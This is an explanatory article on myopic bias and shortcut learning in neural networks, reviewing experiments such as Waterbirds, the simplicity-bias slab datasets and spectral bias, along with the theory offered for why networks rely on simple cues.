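# Myopic bias in neural networks: why models trained on simple cues fail to learn complex relationships

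## What does it mean for a trained model to be myopic?

Myopic bias is the tendency of a neural network to base its predictions on a few easily learned properties of its input and miss other information it could have used. Researchers have found it in networks for images, video and text. A network with this bias can score very well in testing and then fail on inputs that look almost the same to a person. Names for this effect and closely related ones include shortcut learning, simplicity bias and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reacting to the questioner's face.

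The usual example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger labeled the cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another scene by the water, its most specific animal label was "mammal". The obvious explanation is that cows in the training photographs nearly always stood on grass, and that the tagger responded to the grass.

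Three photographs cannot establish that, but the same paper also reports a measured result from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that photograph wildlife from a fixed spot. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine others in the same region. It mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones with most of the scenery removed, so scenery can explain only part of the problem. Lighting and viewpoint also change from one camera to the next.

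### What training asks for

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, that turns an input into a score for each possible label. The label is the right answer that people have attached to an example ("cow"). A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the label: grass, the animal's outline, the pattern of its hide, or in a text a single word or the way words combine. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the label. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out how it would change with each parameter, moving all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeating this many times. Standard training does this for the average loss on the training set:

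$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. This expression has no term for the cues a network uses, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if one responds to cows and the other to grass.

Ordinary testing doesn't separate them either. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidences. This is called in-distribution testing. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which the relations between cues and labels have changed, such as photos of cows on beaches.

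Waterbirds, a standard dataset in this field, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. By the counts in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 4,555 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on its expected background and 240 do not. A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the images correctly but miss all 240 exceptions. It would also score 95% on a test set mixed in the same proportions.

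### The definition and the claim behind it

A model is myopic when its predictions rest on a narrow set of cues, so that it misses other information needed for robust prediction. An image classifier that responds only to texture misses shape and context. A video classifier that works from single frames misses motion, which is all that separates a person sitting down from a person standing up. A sentiment classifier, which labels a review as positive or negative, may track how often words like "not" occur and miss what the sentence does with them. (Researchers also call an agent myopic when it values only near-term reward, which is a different matter.)

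The phrase "needed for robust prediction" matters because every classifier discards information, and should. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an object recogniser ought to ignore an object's position in the picture. Narrowness is a fault only relative to the conditions under which someone wants the model to work, and the training data may contain no trace of those conditions.

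The definition rests on the causal claim that a very large network, though able to model complex relationships in its data, does not learn them if simple cues are enough to handle the data. This claim is about the effect of training, and does not cover models that lack the capacity to learn such relationships. For example, a bag-of-words model, a text classifier whose input records which words occur but not their order, is myopic by construction because it cannot use word order whatever data it gets. Such models can still be useful. ReBias, a training method, builds a deliberately myopic model and pushes a second network to differ from it.

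To support the claim that a network is myopic, an experimenter needs to check that the same architecture can learn the complex cue when the simple one is removed from the training data. Otherwise, the network may have failed to use the complex cue because it was too weak to learn it. The Waterbirds dataset passes this check. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on birds against a plain grey background, it reached 95.5% accuracy on the harder of the two classes.

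### Biased data, biased learner, shortcut

People who call a model biased may be referring to its data, the way it learns, or the faulty rule that results from both. Distinguishing these is useful because fixing one can leave the others in place.

Bias in the data exists before anyone trains a model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a correlation between the label and an input property that is irrelevant to the task. Some of these correlations come from the world, since waterbirds do spend their time near water. Others come from how people collected the data. If every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset. Relevance also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant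 cue and the bird the spurious one.

A learner's bias, usually called inductive bias, is its disposition to find some rules more readily than others given the same data. It depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimisation method, among other things. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have relied on location, so the same biased data would have produced a different outcome. Simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find functions that use simple cues rather than complex ones,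 is also a property of the learner.

The result is a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change because it relies on a cue that is not essential to the task. Geirhos and colleagues call the whole pattern "shortcut learning". A model can solve their stars-and-moons task in at least three ways, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. In-distribution testing cannot distinguish among these rules. A model that relies on location fails when the objects are moved, and one that counts white pixels fails when their sizes are randomised. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* stresses that regarding shape as the correct answer is a human intuition that the training setup does nothing to enforce.

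Myopia and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. One pneumonia classifier detected a metal token that identified the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Together with each hospital's pneumonia rate, this gave reasonably good predictions, even though the token should play no part in a diagnosis. Texture, however, is a relevant cue, because fur is a real property of cats. A classifier that labels a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant treats texture as the whole definition, and removing irrelevant cues from the data would not fix that.

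### A cue can be learned and still go unused

The claim that a network "does not learn" the complex cue can mean two things. The strong reading is that the network does not encode the cue in any usable form. The weak reading is that the network encodes the cue, but the cue has little influence on the output.

Kirichenko and colleagues found clear cases of the weak kind. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the label perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey, the same network reached 94% without further training, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network seems to have simply added the contributions of background and bird. Its scores for an image were close to the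 sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird score, and without a background the bird score determined the prediction.

This network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have learned its bird features there. The same paper partly addresses this with networks trained from scratch on images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the halves were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The paper then tested whether the bottom half could be decoded from the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The decoder did well for harder digits and pictures of clothing. For photographs of cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty was largest, decoding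 accuracy was high only when the training data included some exceptions to the correlation.

The strong reading holds in other cases. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. A linear decoder recovered colour almost without error. It recovered shape much less accurately, and from some layers less accurately than before training, so training had partly erased the shape information. In a separate task with binary inputs, they could decode the harder cue reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear decoders did little better.

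In their work, colour was also perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an *untrained* network. Successful decoding therefore shows that the information survives up to that layer, but concluding that training put it there requires comparison with an untrained network.

If the network still encodes the complex cue, retraining its last layer on a small balanced dataset may be enough, whereas an erased cue has to be learned again. Last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy, but *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations afterwards.

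### How to find out which cue a network uses

Researchers mostly test whether a trained model is myopic by changing the input and watching the output. They can scramble a cue, remove it, or set it against another cue, and each test measures something different.

Scrambling a cue means shuffling its values across the test examples to remove its relation to the label, while leaving everything else unchanged. On Waterbirds, this would mean giving each bird a random background. If accuracy falls to chance, the predictions depended on that cue and nothing left in the input made up for it. If accuracy doesn't change, it didn't depend on the cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), which used synthetic data where every cue predicted the label equally well, scrambling the simplest cue reduced performance to about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect.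 Scrambling all the others left it at 1.00.

Shuffling works less well on natural data, because its cues are correlated. If the backgrounds of wildlife photographs are shuffled, for example, some polar bears end up on coral reefs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrestricted shuffling makes importance scores unreliable because the model has to extrapolate to combinations unlike anything in its training data. The paper proposes restricting the shuffling.

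A conflict test gives a model one input with two cues that point to different labels. In image research, the standard form is the cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. The model's answer shows which cue it followed. Experimenters often summarise the answers to many such images as a shape bias, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. This score measures which cue the model prefers, but it can hide how well the model recognises either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same score, 0.8, as one with 80% and 20%. The test may also be unfair to one of the cues. In one of the paper's examples, a keyboard filled with elephant texture is no longer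 recognisable as a keyboard.

Removal tests measure how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is taken away, for instance by blurring out texture or shuffling image tiles to destroy shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) calls this reliance and distinguishes it from preference. A network can follow a conspicuous cue whenever cues conflict, yet still classify well enough without it. The Waterbirds network above comes close to this, since the background often overrode the bird but the network could still classify birds on grey. Removal tests can also take away the intended cue. If a network still labels a photograph of a pasture "cow" after the cow has been erased, something else is driving the prediction, although this test doesn't identify what.

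However, losses of accuracy are hard to compare across cues. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a loss reflects both how much the network relied on a cue and how much useful information the edit destroyed, and there is no natural way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of distortion. They propose comparing edits that reduce the separation between categories by similar amounts. Small losses can also mislead, because when either of two cues is enough for a correct answer, removing only one may not reduce accuracy.

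A network still receives the blacked-out part of an image as input. In the two-part images with a 0 or 1 on top, Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top half to remove the digit. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that still relies on the top half may treat the black area as a 1.

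## Will a network ignore a complex cue that predicts better?

On data built to test this, networks often ignore a complex cue that predicts better. The clearest evidence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in which Harshay Shah and four co-authors gave networks one simple cue that allowed 95% accuracy and 49 complex cues that each allowed 100%. The networks used the simple cue and stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues made the data themselves, so they could set how well each cue predicted and how difficult it was to extract. The test would be hard to run on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows either value for the cues in a photograph.

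### Cues of known difficulty

Each cue in the synthetic data is a single number. In a "linear" block, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a "slab" block, the classes alternate along the line. A 3-slab block has negatives in the middle and positives on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts.

The paper defines the simplicity of a cue as the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier's decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. (The decision boundary is where the classifier's answer flips from one label to the other.) Other measures of simplicity exist, but this one has the advantage that anyone can read it off the construction:

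| Block | Arrangement of the classes | Linear pieces needed | Best accuracy from this cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | negative, positive | 1 | 100% |
| Noisy linear | negative, mixed, positive | 1 | 95% |
| 3-slab | positive, negative, positive | 2 | 100% |
| 5-slab | five alternating regions | 4 | 100% |
| 7-slab | seven alternating regions | 6 | 100% |

In the noisy linear block, 10% of the examples fall in a band around zero where the number carries no information about the label. A classifier that uses only this number gets half of those examples wrong, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

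A typical input has 50 such numbers, one from a simple block and 49 from complex blocks. To find out which ones a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues used the scrambling test from the previous section. What they call randomised accuracy is how often the classifier $f$ is still right after they scramble a set of cues $S$:

$$\text{Acc}_S(f) = \Pr\big[f(\bar{x}^{S}, x^{S^c}) = y\big]$$

Here $\bar{x}^S$ is the scrambled values, $S^c$ is the remaining cues and $y$ is the label. The test is reliable on this data because the cues are independent given the label, so scrambling them doesn't produce impossible combinations.

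### When every cue predicts perfectly

In the first experiments, mentioned in the previous section, each cue alone could predict the label with 100% accuracy, and the networks relied on the simplest one. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held without a linear cue, as networks given one 5-slab cue and many 7-slab cues relied on the 5-slab cue. Even with 249 complex cues and one linear cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear cue.

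Scrambling all 249 complex cues hardly changed the networks' raw output scores in the cases the paper plotted, even though those cues were informative. The networks stayed about as confident in their answers, so a warning system that flags unusually low confidence would miss inputs in which every complex cue contradicts the simple one.

Relying on one cue also makes a network easy to fool. If a classifier averaged evidence from all $d$ cues, the typical example's distance from the decision boundary would grow like $\sqrt{d}$, and an attacker would have to change many cues at once to flip its answer. In the paper, however, single small perturbations fooled the trained networks across inputs, and nearly all of each perturbation changed the simplest cue.

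The image version of the experiment used the two-part images described in the previous section. Each has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks trained on 50,000 of these images used only the digit. Scrambling the photographs left their performance at 1.00, but scrambling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.52, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the photographs are quite learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% on them alone. The reliance on digits also held for other pairs of digits and pictures, such as planes and ships.

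To check that the networks could learn the complex cues, the experimenters removed the simple cue from the synthetic data and trained again with the same number of examples. The networks then learned the slabs and reached 100%, so neither limited capacity nor too few examples had kept them from learning the slabs before.

### When the complex cue predicts better

Ignoring a redundant cue doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary test data. To test whether networks would ignore complex cues even when doing so made them less accurate, Shah and colleagues combined one noisy linear cue with 49 7-slab cues. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes and, for each size, searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Randomising the linear cue reduced their accuracy to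 about 50%. As before, networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when the linear cue was absent.

The networks' training accuracy was oddly high, between 98.4% and 99.9%, when the linear cue alone can reach only 95%. Of the 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 fall in the uninformative band, and the best linear rule gets about 2,000 of those wrong. The networks memorised most of these 2,000 exceptions instead of learning the slab rule, which would have classified all of them correctly and also worked on new data. Since the simple cue left these errors to correct, a lack of anything more to learn can't explain why the networks failed to learn the slab rule.

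Hermann and Lampinen independently found the same preference in a setting where no cue was perfect. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first half. The hard cue, in the second half, required an exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition alone predicts the answer. The hard cue always matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one. When the easy cue was close to useless, the network relied on the hard cue, so it was able to learn it. But when the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy cue, although following the hard cue would have given more correct answers.

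In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested this on the digit-above-photograph images. In training, the photograph always agreed with the label, but the digit agreed in only 95% of examples. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch, and tested them on a balanced set in which digit and photograph often disagreed. Worst-group accuracy was 0.81%, so in that group the networks followed the digit almost every time, even though training had included many examples where the digit was wrong.

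The networks had still learned a good deal about the photographs. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71%. This is the weak kind of myopia from the previous section, where a network encodes a cue that has little influence on its output.

### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network must behave this way on a stripped-down version of the data. The first coordinate of each input is linear and equals the label, $x_1 = y$. The second is a 3-slab, with $x_2 = 0$ for negative examples and $x_2 = +1$ or $-1$, with equal chance, for positive ones. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random noise. The network has one layer of $k$ hidden units:

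$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \, \max\Big(0, \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}\, x_i\Big)$$

The output weights $v_j$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, and training adjusts only the input weights $w_{ij}$, which start very close to zero. Theorem 1 states that, after a constant number of gradient steps, the network classifies almost all new examples correctly and, with high probability, its weights satisfy

$$|w_{1j}| = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\Big(1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big), \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big)$$

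where $c$ is a constant. The weight on the linear coordinate grows to a substantial size. The weight on the slab coordinate hardly leaves its starting value, and ends up smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

In the proof, $x_1$ always equals the label, so every example that activates a hidden unit pushes its linear weight in the same direction, and after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ that weight is about $t\eta v_j/2$. Positive examples with $x_2 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$ push the slab weight in opposite directions. A unit whose slab weight is near zero responds almost equally to both kinds, so the pushes cancel. To use the slab, some units would have to specialise in $+1$ and others in $-1$, but this has barely begun by the time the linear weight has solved the task.

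The theorem is narrower than the experiments. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, and only the training steps until the loss is close to zero. It also assumes that the linear cue predicts perfectly, just as well as the complex one, so the claim that a network will rely on a simple cue that predicts *worse* rests on the experiments alone.

Later theory has removed some of these restrictions. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied data whose coordinates are independent given the label, where exactly one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and does so with a wide enough gap. They proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if training converges, ends up depending on that coordinate alone, however many of the others could also be used to separate the classes. For this kind of network and data, then,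 training for longer would not lead the network to use the complex cues. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops the assumptions about the structure of the data, and gets its results for the early and middle phases of training by approximating the network while its weights are small.

### What did and didn't help

If the bias came from some incidental choice in training, changing that choice should remove it. Shah and colleagues tried four activation functions, three optimisers, several scales of random starting weights, weight decay, and dropout (switching off random units during training). None of these changes removed the bias on their synthetic data.

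To give the complex cue a head start, they also took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slab cues, blended its weights with random ones in varying proportions, and trained the result on data that also contained a linear cue. Networks that began at most halfway towards the slab solution switched entirely to the linear cue. Those that began closer still relied on the slabs somewhat, but much less than before. Even the unblended network began to use the linear cue, although it could already classify perfectly without it.

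Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, help when the networks make different mistakes. On data with many equally simple 5-slab cues and too few examples to learn them well, single networks scored about 75%. They relied on different cues, so averaging ten of them added about 20 percentage points. On data with one noisy linear cue that gave 75% accuracy and many perfect 7-slab cues, single networks scored 75%. Ensembles of three, five and ten scored the same, because simplicity bias had led every network to rely on the linear cue and make the same mistakes.

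The last attempt was adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly alters each training input to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered input. This should favour using many cues, because a network that does so is harder to fool. In one test, a classifier could have withstood perturbations of size 0.62 by using all the cues, or 0.30 by using only the simpler half. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to resist perturbations up to 0.25, using only the simpler cues. At 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the complex cues, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

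The paper reports the same for the digit-above-photograph images, where adversarial training made networks much more robust but did not get them to use the photograph. (The supporting table lists accuracies of about 0.5 with the photographs randomised, which would imply the opposite. The column is probably mislabelled and refers to randomised digits.)

The finding about optimisers needs a qualification, because the choice of optimiser does affect how much a network learns about the complex cue. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradients. They proved that on one kind of synthetic data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one that uses both informative coordinates. On the digit-above-photograph images with a 95% reliable digit, switching from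 SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 0.81% to 14%, and from 71% to 85% after last-layer retraining. Even with Adam, a network that gets only 14% of its worst group right is still mostly following the digit.

### Suppression, and cues used in order

Training can partly erase a cue that the network doesn't use, as the previous section described. Hermann and Lampinen found that this also happened to cues unrelated to the label, although a decoder still recovered them better than chance. Training generally weakened, or at best preserved, even a cue that often agreed with the label. Such a cue became slightly easier to decode only when its correlation with the label was very high, around 0.9.

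When two cues both predicted the label perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In each case, they favoured the cue that a decoder could recover more easily from an untrained network, whose weights were still random.

In all these experiments, either cue was enough to determine the answer. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, asked what happens when the simple cue only narrows down the answer. The images again paired digits with photographs, but with four labels (automobile, truck, cat and dog), and each digit appeared with only two of them. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with automobiles and cats. The photograph alone determined the label, so a network could get every training example right while ignoring the digit.

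Du then tested the network on all combinations of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. It labeled 99% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. Overall accuracy was 49%, but the network distinguished vehicles from animals correctly 97% of the time, nearly as often as a network trained on photographs alone. It had used the digit to narrow four labels to two, and the photograph to choose between them.

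Du compares this to a decision tree that consults cues in order of complexity. The comparison describes the predictions well, but the network doesn't necessarily consult the cues one after another. It would give the same answers if it added a score from the digit to a score from the photograph and the digit's score was larger. The Waterbirds network in the previous section seemed to add scores in this way.

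In either case, the network had learned from the photograph roughly what it needed to choose between the classes the digit left open. When the digit narrows the options to automobile and cat, the network only has to tell vehicles from animals, so training never requires it to tell a car from a truck. Retraining the last layer on representative data raised accuracy only to 68%, compared with 88% for the network trained on photographs alone, which suggests that the finer distinctions were partly missing from the network's internal representation.

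Du's other datasets show that "simple" is relative. Digits override photographs, but Du also combined digits with an even simpler cue, a white patch in one corner of a black square. The patch narrowed down the possible labels, and the digit determined which of the remaining labels applied. When the simpler cue was enough by itself, the network used it and ignored the more complex one.

### Do these results carry over to natural data?

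Shah and colleagues hedge some of their claims in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They "conjecture" that the harms of simplicity bias hold more widely, and write that it "could" explain why networks fail under changed conditions. The NeurIPS reviewers still thought the paper claimed too much. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected to the repeated use of "explains" for results on toy data, and lowered the score because Shah and colleagues' reply had not resolved the problem.

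Another reviewer made the more basic objection that, for any learner with a preference, someone can construct a dataset on which that preference does harm, so it is no surprise that a bias towards simplicity sometimes hurts. This is right, and it means that the 95% result doesn't show how often networks lose accuracy this way in practice. But the experiments also showed that a large network neither combined a simple cue with 249 complex ones nor turned to the complex ones when the simple one failed, and one could reasonably have expected it to do at least the second.

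A third reviewer suggested that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, might be the cause, and cited work in which a modified loss led networks to learn more than the simplest solution. Cross-entropy can't be the whole cause, because Theorem 1 uses the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example is correct by a set amount. But both losses reward only correct labels, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a loss with an additional objective would help.

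There is less evidence from less artificial data. Morwani and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features to classify real photographs and the Waterbirds images. On Waterbirds, the small network depended almost entirely on three directions in the feature space. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from a different image lowered its accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, while replacing the three directions lowered it to 62.5%. A new network trained without those directions still did well, so the first one had not used all the useful information.

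This matches the pattern in the synthetic data, but a direction in a trained network's features may combine several cues, such as colour and outline. The result shows that the small network used a narrow part of its input. It doesn't show whether that part was simple in a way a person would recognise.

The bias can also be partial. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Each image had a four-pixel patch in the corner whose colour indicated the class. They then tested the network with the colours swapped. If it had used only the patch, it would have got nearly everything wrong, but it got 67% right when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam. The digits are fairly easy to classify and the patch is tiny, so the gap in difficulty may have been too small for the network to rely on the patch alone.

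Judging how much simpler one cue is than another requires a measure of simplicity. Counting linear pieces works for slabs because the experimenters built the slabs into the data. As one reviewer pointed out, the paper offers no method for measuring simplicity in other people's data, and even its assumption that a handwritten digit is simpler than a photograph of a truck rests on intuition.

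## What makes one cue simpler than another for a network?

Researchers measure the simplicity of a cue in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of cues differently. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the notions of simplicity in the literature as inequivalent. One measure is the number of linear pieces, discussed in the previous section. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length, the number of bits needed to state a model and then the labels given that model. Other work looks at how many parameter settings produce a function, how fast the function's output varies, how prominent a cue is in the input, or how early in training a network learns it.

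### How many parameter settings give the same function

A network's parameters determine the function it computes, and many different settings give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map:

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta$$

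Here $\Theta$ is the set of possible parameter settings and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the architecture can express. If the settings that produce a function fill a large volume of $\Theta$, random parameters will often produce that function. Valle Pérez and colleagues asked whether the functions that random parameters produce often are also simple by a separate standard.

They used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single 0-or-1 output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and recorded which function each one produced. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The fitted curve implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.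 All the frequent functions were easy to compress, like the function that always outputs 0, which is a list of 128 zeros.

This fits a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

$P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. The inequality gives only an upper bound on $P(f)$, so it rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones.

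None of this involves training, so to apply the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent picks more or less evenly among the parameter settings that fit the training data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) provides some support for this, reporting that the probability of training finding a given function correlates well with that function's share among random networks that fit the data. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because switching from SGD to Adam in the previous section changed how much a network learned about the complex cue, and the optimiser has no effect on the parameter-function map.

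### Which of several equally good cues do networks choose?

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, applied the volume idea to cues. Their test, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out which property of a card matters. The training images showed coloured triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation each took three values, and the four always changed together. One class might contain only small red ellipses at a certain angle, so any one of the four cues was enough to classify every training image correctly.

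The test images combined the cues' values freely. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculated how often the network's answer matched the class the cue indicated. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue.

The experimenters trained a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), ten times each. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while the ResNet also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When they removed colour from the predictive cues, size became dominant.

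When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as colour had, and none alone accounted for the networks' accuracy on images where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but a network that combined the three known cues could produce the same scores.

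The paper estimates the volume of each cue's region in parameter space indirectly, because volume can't be measured directly in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. For each cue, the experimenters first trained a network on images that combined the cues freely and were labelled by that cue, so that no other cue would work. They then shifted the network's parameters by a random amount and retrained it on images where all the cues agreed. The further they could shift the parameters before the network switched to a different cue, the larger they estimated the original cue's region to be. Networks that began with colour kept using it even after large shifts, while those that began with another cue gradually moved to colour.

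For the other proxy, they joined two trained networks by a curve through parameter space along which the loss stayed close to zero, and looked for the point where the networks on the curve switched from relying on one cue to the other. When one of the trained networks relied on colour and the other on orientation, the networks along most of the curve relied on colour.

Both proxies suggest that solutions based on colour are far more common. But they measure distances, which indicate volumes only if the regions have roughly similar forms. The proxies also don't fully match the networks' choices. According to the shifting test, shape had a larger region than size, but the ResNet relied more on size.

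### How fast the output varies

A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes, and high frequency if it changes quickly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were up to ten times as large. Rahaman and colleagues call this tendency spectral bias.

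They also randomly perturbed the parameters of a trained network and found that the fast waves deteriorated before the slow ones. A network can apparently produce fast waves only if its parameters are finely tuned to one another, so functions that contain them occupy a small volume of parameter space.

For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten cycles takes about a hundred times as long to learn as a wave with one. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain such differences with the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one input changes a very wide network's output on another. The kernel splits the learning task into separate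 patterns, its eigenfunctions, and the network fits each at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother patterns are easier to learn.

Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how quickly the network's output changes from one picture to another. People sometimes confuse this with image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture, and take spectral bias to mean that networks prefer blurry images or coarse image features. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of frequency.

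Suppose one classifier's score is the amount of a fine checkerboard pattern in the image, and another classifier switches its answer every time the image's average brightness rises by 1%. The checkerboard has a very high image frequency, but the first classifier's score rises linearly with the pattern's strength, so its function has a very low frequency. Average brightness is the coarsest property of an image, but the second classifier's function has a high frequency because its answer switches so often, so spectral bias would favour the checkerboard classifier.

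Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested whether networks find coarse image features easier by adding waves of chosen frequencies to the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs and checking how readily networks learned them. Networks learned slow waves more easily and never learned the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. When the waves ran along particular image patterns, networks most readily learned those along the coarse patterns that are common in natural photographs. So the two frequencies are connected here, but the connection seems to come from what photographs contain.

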